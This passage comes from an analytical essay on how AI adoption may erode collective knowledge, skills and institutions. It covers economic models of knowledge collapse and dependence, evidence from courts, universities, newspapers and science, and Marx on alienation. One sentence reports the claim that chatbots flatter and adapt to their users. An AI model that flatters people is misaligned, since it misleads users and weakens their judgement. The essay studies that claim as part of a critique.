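With α = 1.5, chosen effort is of order X. With α = 1.2, it is of order X^2.5.

If an already low stock of general knowledge falls to a hundredth of its level, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a ten-thousandth. With α = 1.5, the effort people choose to make falls only to a hundredth, so at low enough levels they do more than maintenance requires and knowledge grows back. With α = 1.2, their effort falls to a hundred-thousandth, so at low enough levels they do too little and the remaining knowledge disappears. Having no general knowledge is then a stable state in which a society can become stuck.

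The dividing line is α = 1.25, where chosen effort is also of order X². In economic terms, α determines the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The trap exists only if this elasticity is above 4. If the reward fell by 10%, effort would fall by 19% with an elasticity of 2 and by 41% with an elasticity of 5.

The number 4 depends on the model's details. In one extension, a person's contribution to general knowledge is proportional to e^β instead of e, and the dividing line becomes 4/β. If β is one half, so that someone who makes four times the effort contributes only twice as much, the elasticity has to be above 8.

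### How strongly do people respond?

Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. It probably varies widely. Doctors, lawyers and engineers keep up their training because of licences, legal liability and their reputations, and Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory medical training makes effort less elastic. An elasticity above 4 seems unlikely for surgeons but more plausible for unpaid work, such as answering strangers' questions, which people can drop as soon as it becomes less rewarding.

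Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing public contributions across firms or teams that introduce AI at different times. This would measure how people respond to AI, whereas the model's elasticity describes how they respond to a change in reward, so the result could not be compared directly with 4. Kallel and El Louadi warn that their design would not recover the model's parameter. Stack Overflow's decline can't be used to estimate the elasticity either, because nobody knows how much the reward for posting there fell. A more direct test would be to pay some contributors for new answers and see how many more they write.

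Kallel and El Louadi also object that people may redirect the effort AI saves them. A programmer who no longer spends her mornings on routine faults might investigate an unusual one and publish what she finds. They argue that if people did this systematically, the model's central mechanism would fail. That seems right, but the workplace studies they cite measure productivity, not whether workers use the time saved to add to public knowledge.

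### How better AI could lead to worse decisions

An example with invented numbers shows what the model predicts as AI improves. A community has 10,000 people, with α = 1.2, λ = 1 and Σ² = 0.1. A decision is good only if its general and context-specific parts are both right. Without AI, people get the context-specific part right 68% of the time. General knowledge drains away if its stock falls below a level called the tipping point.

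| Precision of AI advice | Tipping point | Long-run stock, X | General part right | Context-specific part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.001 | 5.7 | 98% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.009 | 3.9 | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 2.2 | 86% | 76% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 76% | 78% | 59% |
| 0.56 | – | 0 | 0% | 79% | 0% |

At first AI helps, because the gain in context-specific knowledge outweighs the loss of general knowledge. Decisions are best when the AI's precision is about 0.2. Beyond that, the community would be better off with less accurate AI, and at 0.5 it is worse off than with no AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare has a single peak like this, under a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own case.

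The community reaches the "complete-collapse threshold" at an AI precision just below 0.56. Before that point, a well-informed community stays well informed unless a shock pushes its stock of knowledge below the tipping point. Beyond it, no positive stock can last, however much people know at the start. The long-run stock drops abruptly, from almost 0.6 just before the threshold to zero just after.

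An elasticity below 4 rules out the trap, but general knowledge can still decline severely. With α = 1.5 and the other numbers unchanged, people make good decisions 69% of the time without AI, 82% of the time with an AI precision of 5, and only 10% of the time with a precision of 10. At that highest precision, the AI's advice is almost perfect, but hardly anyone has the general knowledge to use it. Unlike a trapped community, this one would recover if the AI became less accurate or people stopped using it.

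These results depend heavily on the assumption that context-specific advice is useless to someone without general knowledge. But a patient can benefit from the right antibiotic without understanding bacteria. If AI can turn its advice into a finished decision, the person receiving it may need much less general knowledge than the model requires. The assumption is more reasonable for a doctor who has to decide whether the AI has misread an unusual case.

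Kallel and El Louadi expect AI advice to get worse as public knowledge declines, and consider this the theory's most distinctive prediction. But it is an addition to the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which AI stays equally accurate however little people know.

### Would general knowledge really fall to zero?

Everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older experts, who may teach and correct others because they care about their successors or their reputation. The essay compares them to grandmothers, who in every human population that anthropologists have studied go on supporting their families after they can no longer have children. If such experts make a steady contribution, s, the equation becomes

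1/X′ = 1/(X + λE + s) + Σ²

With s above zero, the stock can't stay at zero even if everyone else stops making an effort.

In the example with α = 1.2, the whole community added about 7.6 to general knowledge in each period before AI. Suppose dedicated experts add 0.1 per period, a little over 1% of that. When AI reaches a precision of 0.56, the stock of general knowledge then settles at about 1.6 instead of zero. Even if AI became so accurate that everyone else stopped contributing, the stock would settle at about 0.95, enough to get the general part right 67% of the time.

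This is a serious objection to the prediction of total collapse, but a weaker reason to expect no lasting harm, because today's experts will retire. Robbins's proposal to create senior posts for auditing AI output would help keep existing experts involved, but someone would still have to train their replacements.

The model also assumes that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge, which is false as a general claim. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now public knowledge that any biologist can use. In 2026, AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

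Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated this objection and extended their model so that AI produces useful new data by itself. The equation is the same as the one with dedicated experts, except that s now stands for AI's contribution. General knowledge no longer falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces human effort and therefore the stock of knowledge. That conclusion assumes that AI's advice improves while its discoveries stay fixed. In practice, the same technical progress probably improves both. If AI alone added 7.6 per period in the example, it would replace everything that people had contributed before.

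Much therefore depends on the subject. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI can most easily produce sound new knowledge where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal proofs, and defend their original assumption for subjects where checking is slow or expensive. This distinction is reasonable, since a computer can check a proof in minutes, but finding out whether a treatment prevents strokes over ten years requires following patients for that long. AI's success in mathematics is much weaker evidence that medicine could do without people who learn from their cases.

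### Should regulators limit how accurate AI is?

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could add random noise to AI advice, because accurate advice reduces effort. Under their policy, the regulator first suppresses the advice completely until general knowledge recovers. It then allows the advice again, but permanently limits its accuracy to the level that is best in the long run.

In the example with α = 1.2, that limit is a precision of about 0.2. If the stock had fallen to 0.1, the limit alone would be enough, because the stock would still be above the tipping point at that precision, which is 0.009. If the stock had fallen to 0.005, the limit would come too late, but a temporary ban would still work because the tipping point without AI is only 0.001. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from the researchers' own centre, the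 MIT Stone Center, describes the two-phase policy as generally necessary, but according to the paper, the ban is unnecessary if the community still has enough general knowledge.

The case for the policy also depends on how one weighs the harm it does. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so losses during a temporary ban don't affect the result, however long the ban lasts. Patients who received worse diagnoses during those years would reasonably object. The permanent limit would also do continuing harm, because doctors would sometimes make mistakes that the unrestricted system would have prevented. To justify the limit, a regulator would need to know roughly what level is best, which depends on the unmeasured elasticity.

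Kallel and El Louadi think the policy of making AI less accurate is politically infeasible. No company wants to make its product worse, and a country that imposed the policy alone would put its own firms at a disadvantage. An international agreement would be hard to verify, and hard to write because accuracy has many dimensions. They argue that rules for particular professions are more realistic, since several professions already restrict how people may give advice. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer adds that the American economy specialises in selling personalised information and predictions, so the United States would have strategic reasons to resist reform. Robbins objects on principle to degrading AI and would support experts instead.

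Another, less objectionable policy is to improve how people pool what they learn. In the model, this always raises long-run welfare and makes collapse less likely. If 100,000 people shared their knowledge in the example instead of 10,000, the collapse threshold would rise from a little under 0.56 to about 1.15. But for very large communities, the threshold rises slowly, with the logarithm of their size, so pooling may not keep up if AI improves quickly.

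AI could do some of this pooling itself, for example by summarising what thousands of doctors have found. In another extension, improving AI has the same effect as enlarging the community. Unless this effect is strong, general knowledge still vanishes as AI becomes extremely accurate. With α = 1.2, AI would have to enlarge the effective community about twelvefold for each unit of precision to prevent this.

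*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that trains on people's beliefs and then influences those beliefs. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning. Systems that train on local or specialised data reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one subject. This suggests that a profession might do better to maintain its own system than to rely on the general model everyone else uses.

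### When people copy successful colleagues

In the knowledge-collapse model, people choose sensibly for themselves but neglect the effect on others. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) shows that a society could also get stuck just because people copy whoever is doing well at the moment, even if their choices don't affect public knowledge.

In this model, people who work without AI earn an amount equal to their skill, which lies between 0 and 1, while people who work with AI earn b regardless of skill. Skill rises towards 1 with unaided practice and fades towards 0 with AI use. From time to time, each person compares earnings with a random colleague. If the two work differently, the person may switch to the colleague's way of working, and the more the colleague earns, the more likely the switch.

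In a society of experts, everyone earns 1, so AI spreads only if b is above 1. Returning to independent work is much harder. Someone who gives up AI after long dependence has almost no skill, so she earns very little at first. She earns more as she practises, but she may return to AI before she has regained much skill. Independent work spreads only if the average skill of people like her, over the time they work without AI, is above b.

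How much skill they regain depends on how quickly they learn compared with how often they reconsider. Lambiotte's main example uses a ratio of 0.4, which would fit people who reconsider about once a week and skills that take about five weeks to adapt. Dependent users then return to independent work only if b falls below about 0.32. This assumes that AI-assisted work doesn't lose value as more people use AI.

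If b is 0.6, a society of experts and a society of dependent users both persist. Among experts, a person who tries AI earns 0.6 while her colleagues earn 1, so few copy her. Among dependent users, Lambiotte's formulas imply that a person who gives up AI holds out for about a week and a half on average, with an average skill of 0.26. On average, she persuades only about 0.57 others to join her. A hundred such people would persuade 57, who would persuade about 33, and the movement would die out. The dependent users would go on earning 0.6 each, although they would each earn 1 in a society of experts.

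A temporary advantage could move a society from one state to the other. Lambiotte simulated 10,000 people who mostly worked without AI, with b at 0.6, then raised b to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and later returned it to 0.6. When the boost lasted 15 weeks, none of the 20 simulated societies was still dependent long after it ended. With a 16-week boost, 30% were, and with a 17-week boost, all were.

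The model's weakest assumption is that people never look ahead. In the same example, someone who kept working without AI would reach a skill of 0.6 in less than five weeks and earn more than her colleagues from then on. Many people would accept five bad weeks for that, and medical students accept years of training before they earn anything. Lambiotte lists forward-looking decisions as a possible extension of the model.

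The trap is more believable for skills that take years to learn. If people still reconsidered every week but a skill took five years to adapt, b would have to fall below about 0.01 before independent work could spread by imitation. Someone would have to pay for several years of unproductive training, a problem firms already face with novices.

Lambiotte also finds that if people relearn twice as fast, the point at which they return to independent work rises from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting doesn't change that point, but it does affect how easily a temporary boost causes lock-in. The boost has to last about 37 weeks if people forget four times more slowly than in the main example, and about 11 weeks if they forget four times faster. The lack of evidence on relearning therefore makes it hard to judge whether dependence could be reversed.

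Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion by assuming that people need some existing ability to learn, which makes recovery extremely slow once ability approaches zero. In their model, autonomy abruptly gives way to dependence when AI's capability passes about 0.85, and doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most human ability. Their assumption would fit advanced skills that build on simpler ones better than a complete beginner's first steps, since every expert started without the skill.

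### Similarity, competition and the remaining experts

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), published a month before Lambiotte's paper, presents a closely related model that includes an effect that limits AI use. If AI makes people's work more alike, as Doshi and Hauser found with short stories, AI-assisted work becomes less valuable as more people use AI. When this loss is large enough compared with the effect of fading skills, the model has only one stable outcome, so the society can't get stuck.

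Making AI output more varied is good for readers, but it weakens the brake. In one of Frigerio and colleagues' examples, more varied output barely lowers the benefit at which people take up AI, from 0.96 to 0.95. But once AI is widespread, people keep using it until its benefit falls to 0.65, instead of 0.79. They don't conclude that AI output should be monotonous, since variety has benefits that the example leaves out.

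Competition could push the other way. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) describes an arms race in which each person uses AI heavily to avoid falling behind a benchmark, although everyone would prefer that all used it less. A person in such a race could know that her skills were fading and still have no good reason to stop unless others did too. An employer or profession could help by setting common rules.

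Average skill is a poor measure of how close a society is to becoming stuck in dependence on AI. Frigerio and colleagues show that the same average can describe a population in which nearly everyone is moderately skilled or one divided between experts and people who can do almost nothing without AI. Lambiotte simulated societies in which 70% of people used AI and average skill was 0.6. When enough of the people working without AI were skilled, the society returned to independent work, but when most of the skill belonged to AI users, everyone ended up dependent. In that example, a unit of skill counted about three times as much toward recovery if it belonged to someone still working without AI, because AI users keep losing skill until they stop using it. To tell these societies apart, a survey would have to test how well the people who still work without AI can do the job, as well as measure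 how many people use AI and the average skill of the whole population.

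## How might AI weaken courts, universities, the press and science?

The models of dependence leave out rules about who may decide, who must give reasons and who checks the work. Courts and universities have many such rules, and some, such as the rule that a lawyer must read every case she cites, protect skill. But AI might weaken the rules as well as the skills. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, make the best-known argument that it will. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", a phrase they kept in their June 2026 revision.

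### The argument

By an institution they mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or education, as distinct from any one hospital or school. Their reasoning, which Hartzog and Silbey set out at length in drafts from January 2026, comes down to four premises:

1. An institution lasts only if it can adapt and if people inside and outside it accept its authority.
2. For this it needs expertise that people pass on, decisions that others can question, and ties between people.
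3. AI undermines all three when people use it as its designers intend.
4. People under pressure to save time and money will not reliably use it in any other way.

They conclude that the more AI an institution uses, the more rigid and less legitimate it becomes, until it fails.

They argue that AI harms an institution's expertise whether it is right or wrong. If it is right, staff become less skilled, and the institution loses its usual way of keeping knowledge up to date, in which each person adapts what a predecessor taught. If it is wrong, someone has to repair the damage or the errors spread. The first claim fits what Beane saw among trainee surgeons, but it is too general. Southmead's whiteboard replaced a mental task without harming the maternity unit, so much depends on whether people were learning from the task.

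They imagine a taxpayer who learns that she owes $100,000 because a government AI system found unpaid taxes, though no official knows how, and a judge who defends a long sentence by saying that her AI system balances the aims of punishment in an unknowable but reliable way. People can't contest or improve a rule they can't see. They add that AI has nothing at stake, so it won't defy a superior as a person might. Their example of such a person is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a computer's warning of American missiles as a false alarm.

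The third part concerns human ties. Chatbots flatter and adapt to their users, so people may get less practice at handling disagreement, which institutions need in order to change. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of people who had received shoddy AI-generated work from colleagues. Of these people, 50% thought the colleague less capable and 42% thought the colleague less trustworthy. This is weak evidence about AI itself, since people also think less of colleagues who send shoddy work they did themselves.

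### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, wrote a response whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* He objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI-using institutions with. They seem to have in mind ideal courts and universities, but real ones are often slow, expensive and closed to people without money. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to flawed AI help is usually no help. The objection is a good one, even though Perlman's school promotes AI and he disclosed that the chatbot Claude helped him draft the response.

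Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He thinks Perlman's objection is somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey are writing about how AI affects the roles and norms that hold an institution together. He reads Perlman as asking for an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, and the other two as asking for precaution against an irreversible catastrophe. But Horwitz also doubts that AI started the institutions' problems, though he thinks it is making them worse. In 2020, reporters at the New York Times rebelled against the editor of its separate opinion pages, and the publisher gave way. Horwitz thinks this showed that respect for roles and hierarchy had already weakened.

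Perlman is right that a fair test must use real institutions, but this doesn't defeat the argument, because a flawed institution can still get worse. A slow court that corrects its mistakes may be better than a fast one that can't. Precaution would also do harm, much of it to people who currently go without legal help.

### Is the harm in the design or in the adoption?

The first two premises are reasonable. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) supports them by distinguishing safety from legitimacy. A system might classify every benefit claim correctly while claimants have no meaningful way to challenge the rule it applies. Reducing errors would not solve that problem. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh considers it a form of alienation when people cannot understand their institutions.

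The third premise is weaker. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026) introduces an interview with Hartzog and Silbey by explaining that they blame the design of AI systems, not necessarily their misuse. In their January drafts, they write that AI harms institutions even in its "most optimal deployments". But if an official uses the same AI system from the taxpayer example to find a discrepancy, checks it, and shows the taxpayer the payment she failed to declare, she can dispute the demand as easily as she could before AI. Only the procedure has changed from the earlier case. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise describes the danger as agencies deploying AI in ways that weaken reason-giving, participation and review.

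Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas is also hard to maintain now that AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises their paper but thinks its criticisms apply to current generative AI and not to every possible kind.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. If people nearly always take the shortcut, it makes little practical difference whether one blames the tool or its users. Hartzog and Silbey say that safeguards tend to erode where people face strong incentives to make money or finish quickly, and there is plenty of evidence for that. But one of their footnotes describes how law schools resisted. When commercial legal databases offered them discounts for training students on their products, the schools responded by building free public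 databases. Hartzog and Silbey's remedies also assume that people can control adoption. In a slightly later January draft, they call for bans on practices such as facial-recognition surveillance, and their conclusion makes a narrower claim than the title, warning about AI that people have "fully embraced and implemented indiscreetly".

AI makes it easy to skip the work through which an institution teaches, explains its decisions and corrects its mistakes. The institution suffers if nobody insists that people still do that work.

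AI could weaken these institutions in three ways. The first is overload, when people receive more material than they can check. This is likely because, as Lovén (2026) explains in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, AI has reduced the effort of producing plausible work faster than the effort of verifying it. The second is substitution, when AI makes a judgement that a person was supposed to make. The third is loss of trust, which can occur even when the work is sound. These problems call for different remedies. For example, hiring more judges would relieve overload but would not stop a judge from signing whatever the AI drafts.

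### Courts

The evidence on overload is strongest for the American federal courts. From 2005 to 2022, people without lawyers brought about 11% of non-prisoner civil cases. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share had reached 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 for 2026 up to May.

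The rise is hard to explain without AI, though Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused it. It happened in nearly every state, and mainly in cases where writing a clear complaint is much of the work, such as civil-rights and consumer-credit disputes. Patent cases hardly rose at all. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged 1 of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, and 18% of those from early 2026.

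Each motion, order or hearing adds an entry to a court's records. By mid-2025, cases involving people without lawyers were producing 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case had risen by 38%, so most of the increase came from the number of cases, which had almost doubled (2.58 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 1.87). Entries also rose by 23% per case when both sides had lawyers. Courts can't add judges on their own, because Congress sets the number. Yet cases took no longer to finish. Judges and their staff may have been working harder or giving each case less attention, but these records don't show which.

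Shah and Levy also compared how cases ended for people without lawyers, among those that ended within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before AI | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says it is unclear whether people are getting more justice, because those without lawyers still very rarely win. That may understate the change, since settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of the people who settled presumably got something they otherwise wouldn't have, though nobody has yet studied the settlement terms.

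In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined individual complaints and found worse outcomes. Complaints with signs of AI drafting contained more citations, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. This gap is compatible with the stable outcomes in the table, because only about 14% of the recent complaints in the study showed an excess of such signs, so a 7.5-point gap would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about one point. AI may not have caused the gap, since people with weak claims have more trouble finding a lawyer and so have more reason to use a chatbot. The complaints with signs of AI drafting came disproportionately from people who had not filed before in the sample, which suggests that AI is bringing in new litigants as well as helping habitual ones file more.

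Invented citations add to the burden on courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases involving AI-generated errors. It lists 574 American cases from the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). In an analysis of 3,609 such errors, 53% were citations of cases that do not exist. People without lawyers were involved in 60% of the American cases. The database relies on volunteers to report cases, so some of the growth may come from better reporting. It also omits errors that nobody caught.

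Most of these errors come from how people use the tool. In a New York trademark dispute described in The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without reading the cases himself. The judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She objected to his refusal to verify the results, and said she did not oppose using AI for research and writing.

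The episode partly supports both sides of the argument about institutions. The lawyer kept taking the shortcut even after the court had warned him, as the fourth premise predicts. But the court noticed, explained what he had done wrong and enforced a rule older than AI. Such a rule may outlast newer rules that require lawyers to label AI-assisted work. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the legal journalist Joe Patrice predicts that labels will become useless once AI is part of all the software lawyers use.

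There is less evidence of judges substituting AI for their own work. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases spotted serious errors. Both later said that their staff had used AI to help draft the rulings. Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They disagree with colleagues who want models to interpret contracts and statutes or even decide whole cases. Even if better models resolved concerns about accuracy, the objection that judges would be giving up their own judgement would remain.

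Judge Linda Kevins of New York has warned that fake opinions may harm the reputation of the judges whose names appear on them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). This harm is plausible, but no one has measured it.

### Universities

A university promises employers and the public that its graduates know certain things. In a 2024 study, Peter Scarfe and colleagues tested that promise at the University of Reading in England by submitting answers written entirely by GPT-4 to take-home psychology exams. They used the names of 33 invented students and didn't tell the markers. The markers failed to flag 94% of the submissions, and gave them grades that averaged about half a degree class higher than those of real students. Newer models are much more capable, so AI-written answers would probably be harder to detect now.

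When students substitute AI for their own work, a university is less able to certify learning, even if many students learn as much as before. The obvious remedy is to hold some examinations without AI, as Quinn favours for dental students. Some American school districts have gone further and banned students from using generative AI, but a university can still let students use it while they study. Examinations without AI can take a lot of staff time. A 15-minute oral examination for each of 200 students takes 50 hours, before any marking or appeals. A university that holds them may overload its staff and then be tempted to let AI do the examining.

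Hartzog and Silbey argue that higher education works through people seeking explanations together, and that AI displaces this. Evidence from teaching doesn't always support them. In a 2025 trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard, 194 physics students took one lesson with a specially designed AI tutor and another in a class built around active discussion. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor still relied on experts' judgement, because instructors had written the material and supplied worked solutions. The trial covered only two lessons and did not measure whether students became better at arguing with one another, which is closer to Hartzog and Silbey's concern.

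In discussing trust, they cite a dispute at Northeastern University in Boston as a case of AI replacing professors, but the professor involved was still teaching the course. According to the New York Times, a student asked for her tuition fees back after finding that he had used ChatGPT to help prepare his course materials. She also objected that the course restricted students' own use of AI. The professor might have avoided much of the trouble by telling students what he had done, though some would still have felt short-changed.

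### The press

Newsrooms have adopted AI, mostly without disclosing it. In 2025 Jenna Russell and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on 186,000 articles from about 1,500 American newspapers and estimated that 9% were partly or wholly AI-generated. When they checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand, only five disclosed any use of AI. The detector can't show whether AI replaced some of the writing or the reporting itself. One reporter might attend a council meeting and have AI turn her notes into prose, while an editor elsewhere has AI rewrite the council's press release without anyone questioning the council. The two articles could look much the same to a reader.

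Automation can also extend coverage. The Associated Press began automating its company earnings stories in 2014, well before generative AI, and went from about 300 a quarter to more than 3,000. Many were about firms its reporters had never had time to cover.

The greater danger to the press may come from outside the newsroom, if AI summaries keep readers from visiting news sites. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When a Google search page included an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link within the summary in 1% of visits. Some of this difference may reflect the questions, since a summary is more likely to appear, and to be enough, when someone wants a simple fact. The figures also cover all websites, not just news sites. But a newspaper that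 pays for reporting with advertisements and subscriptions needs people to visit, as Tailwind needed programmers to read its documentation.

A newspaper could ban AI from its newsroom and still lose its readers this way. Similarly, Cohen-Sasson points out that AI may reshape courts from below even if they never formally adopt it. Arguments about whether institutions adopt AI wisely therefore leave out part of the problem. Payment from AI companies for the reporting they use is a more likely remedy for lost readers than better rules for journalists.

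AI answers could also damage trust in the news. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. Today's assistants may well do better, but a reader who catches an error may still blame the broadcaster whose name appears beside it.

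### Science

In a 2026 Nature study, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier. But AI-assisted research as a whole covered about a 5% narrower range of topics, and there was 22% less engagement among papers building on it.

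The individual differences are probably too large to be effects of AI alone, because ambitious and well-funded scientists are more likely to adopt new methods. Selection could explain some of the narrowing too, but Hao and colleagues plausibly argue that AI contributes by drawing scientists towards questions with plenty of data. This partly supports Hartzog and Silbey's fear that AI will push universities towards whatever they can quantify. A 5% contraction is far from destruction, however, and may even be worthwhile if the crowded topics are unusually fruitful. The study covers papers going back to 1980, so most of its evidence is about older forms of machine learning rather than papers that chatbots helped to write.

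In 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues published a study of preprints (papers posted before peer review) in Science. Researchers who began writing with language models then posted considerably more papers, with the largest gains among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. Many of them presumably have to write in a second language, so AI seems to have removed an unfair obstacle. But the study also found that polished, complex writing was no longer a sign of good work, and among AI-assisted papers it tended to go with lower quality. An editor with hundreds of submissions therefore has to examine the research itself, which is the kind of overload that Lovén's argument predicts.

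Overloaded reviewers may then turn to AI themselves. Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection, classified about 21% of the reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. The company has an interest in finding such text, though Shah and Levy got only one false alarm in 800 older legal complaints with the same detector. If the figure is about right, a fifth of the reviews came from people who may not have formed their own judgement. Authors could reasonably doubt that such reviews are worth waiting months for, since a chatbot could have given them one in a minute.

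A year earlier, the same conference had tried a different approach in a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews. An AI system read reviewers' drafts and pointed out vague or mistaken comments. About 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews. They still had to read the paper and form their own opinion of it. Similar technology replaced reviewers' judgement in one case and helped them express it in the other, which suggests that the harm is not inherent in the design.

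### Separating AI from older causes

Trust in many of these institutions was falling long before ChatGPT. Gallup found that 72% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976, but only 34% did in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The share with high confidence in higher education fell from 57% in 2015 to 36% in 2023. It then rose to 42% in 2025, while many students were taking up AI. Politics, cost and partisan news could easily affect these figures more than AI does, so national polls can't show whether AI has reduced trust.

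The court studies suggest better comparisons. Shah and Levy compared kinds of cases in which AI should be very useful with kinds in which it should be of little use. Cohen-Sasson compared freely written complaints with those on the courts' own forms, which leave less room for AI drafting. These methods help explain who files and what they write, but they don't measure trust or the quality of judges' reasoning.

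A court system with many similar districts could randomly give some districts an AI system that sorts filings and checks whether cited cases exist, give others a system that drafts decisions, and leave the rest as they are. Researchers could measure the effect on overload by tracking backlogs and the time judges spend on each case. To test whether judges were substituting the AI's judgment for their own, they could plant errors in some of the drafts for mock cases, and ask judges to defend a sample of their real decisions without notes. They could also survey people whose cases the courts had decided, after telling a random half exactly how the court had used AI.

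If AI's design is the cause, judges' reasoning should deteriorate in both groups of districts that use AI. If adoption matters more, it should deteriorate mainly where AI drafts the decisions. A general decline in trust would affect all the districts alike, so it would not distort the comparison. But people form opinions of "the courts" partly from news about courts elsewhere. One scandal over an AI-written judgment could lower trust in every district, including those that had never used AI, and comparing districts would not reveal the effect.

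## What do theories of alienation say is lost, even if the work is done well?

Suppose that when courts tested AI, verdicts stayed accurate, judges could defend them without notes, cases moved faster, and people trusted the courts as much as before. Philosophers who write about alienation care about how people relate to their work, their institutions and one another, as well as about results, so they think people might still have lost something. They disagree about what the loss would be. Some describe a loss that almost any delegation to AI could cause, and others describe one that depends on who owns the AI or how an employer introduces it.

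### Marx's four kinds of estrangement

The best-known theory comes from Marx's *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*. Marx begins by claiming that industrial workers of his day became poorer as they produced more. He describes them as estranged from the product of their work, which belongs to the people they depend on and makes those people stronger. For example, a mill owner sells the cloth a weaver makes and buys more looms.

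Marx then argues that if the cloth was someone else's from the start, the weaver's working hours must have been too. She is estranged from her own activity because she has sold those hours and would stop weaving if she no longer needed the wage.

Species-being is Marx's term for the human capacity to produce consciously, freely and for one another as members of a kind. He explains it by comparing people with animals. Bees build only what they or their young immediately need, while people choose what to make, make things even when they don't need them, and care whether the result is beautiful. Someone who works only to stay alive is estranged from species-being because she uses this capacity merely as a means of survival. The weaver is also estranged from other people, because if neither the cloth nor her working hours belong to her, they must belong to someone else, whom she meets as an owner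 with power over her.

Bárzana (2026), in *The Shape of Estrangement in Marx's 1844 Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts*, reads Marx's account as a chain in which each kind of estrangement presupposes the next. The last kind also presupposes the first, because one group can own what another makes only by keeping the materials and tools from the makers. On this reading, an employee can enjoy her job and still be alienated, because alienation depends on whether her activity belongs to her. If it depended on enjoyment, Bárzana points out, an employer could cure it with games or yoga sessions.

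Nieto, in *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication*, applies Marx to AI. He describes language models as human abilities turned into an object that recombines traces of what countless anonymous people have written. He argues that under capitalism these abilities return to dominate the people they came from. A good example is a programmer who answered strangers' questions on Stack Overflow and now competes for work with a model that learned from her answers. But this is mainly a complaint about ownership. If the public owned the model and shared its income, much of the complaint would disappear, even though the programmer would have just as little to do.

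### Producing for other people

A single worker could lose control of her product and her hours, but estrangement from species-being and from other people concerns what people do for one another. Marx's *Comments on James Mill, Éléments D'économie Politique*, also written in 1844, describes market exchange as a kind of pretence in which I make something you need, but only to get what you have, so I have really produced for myself.

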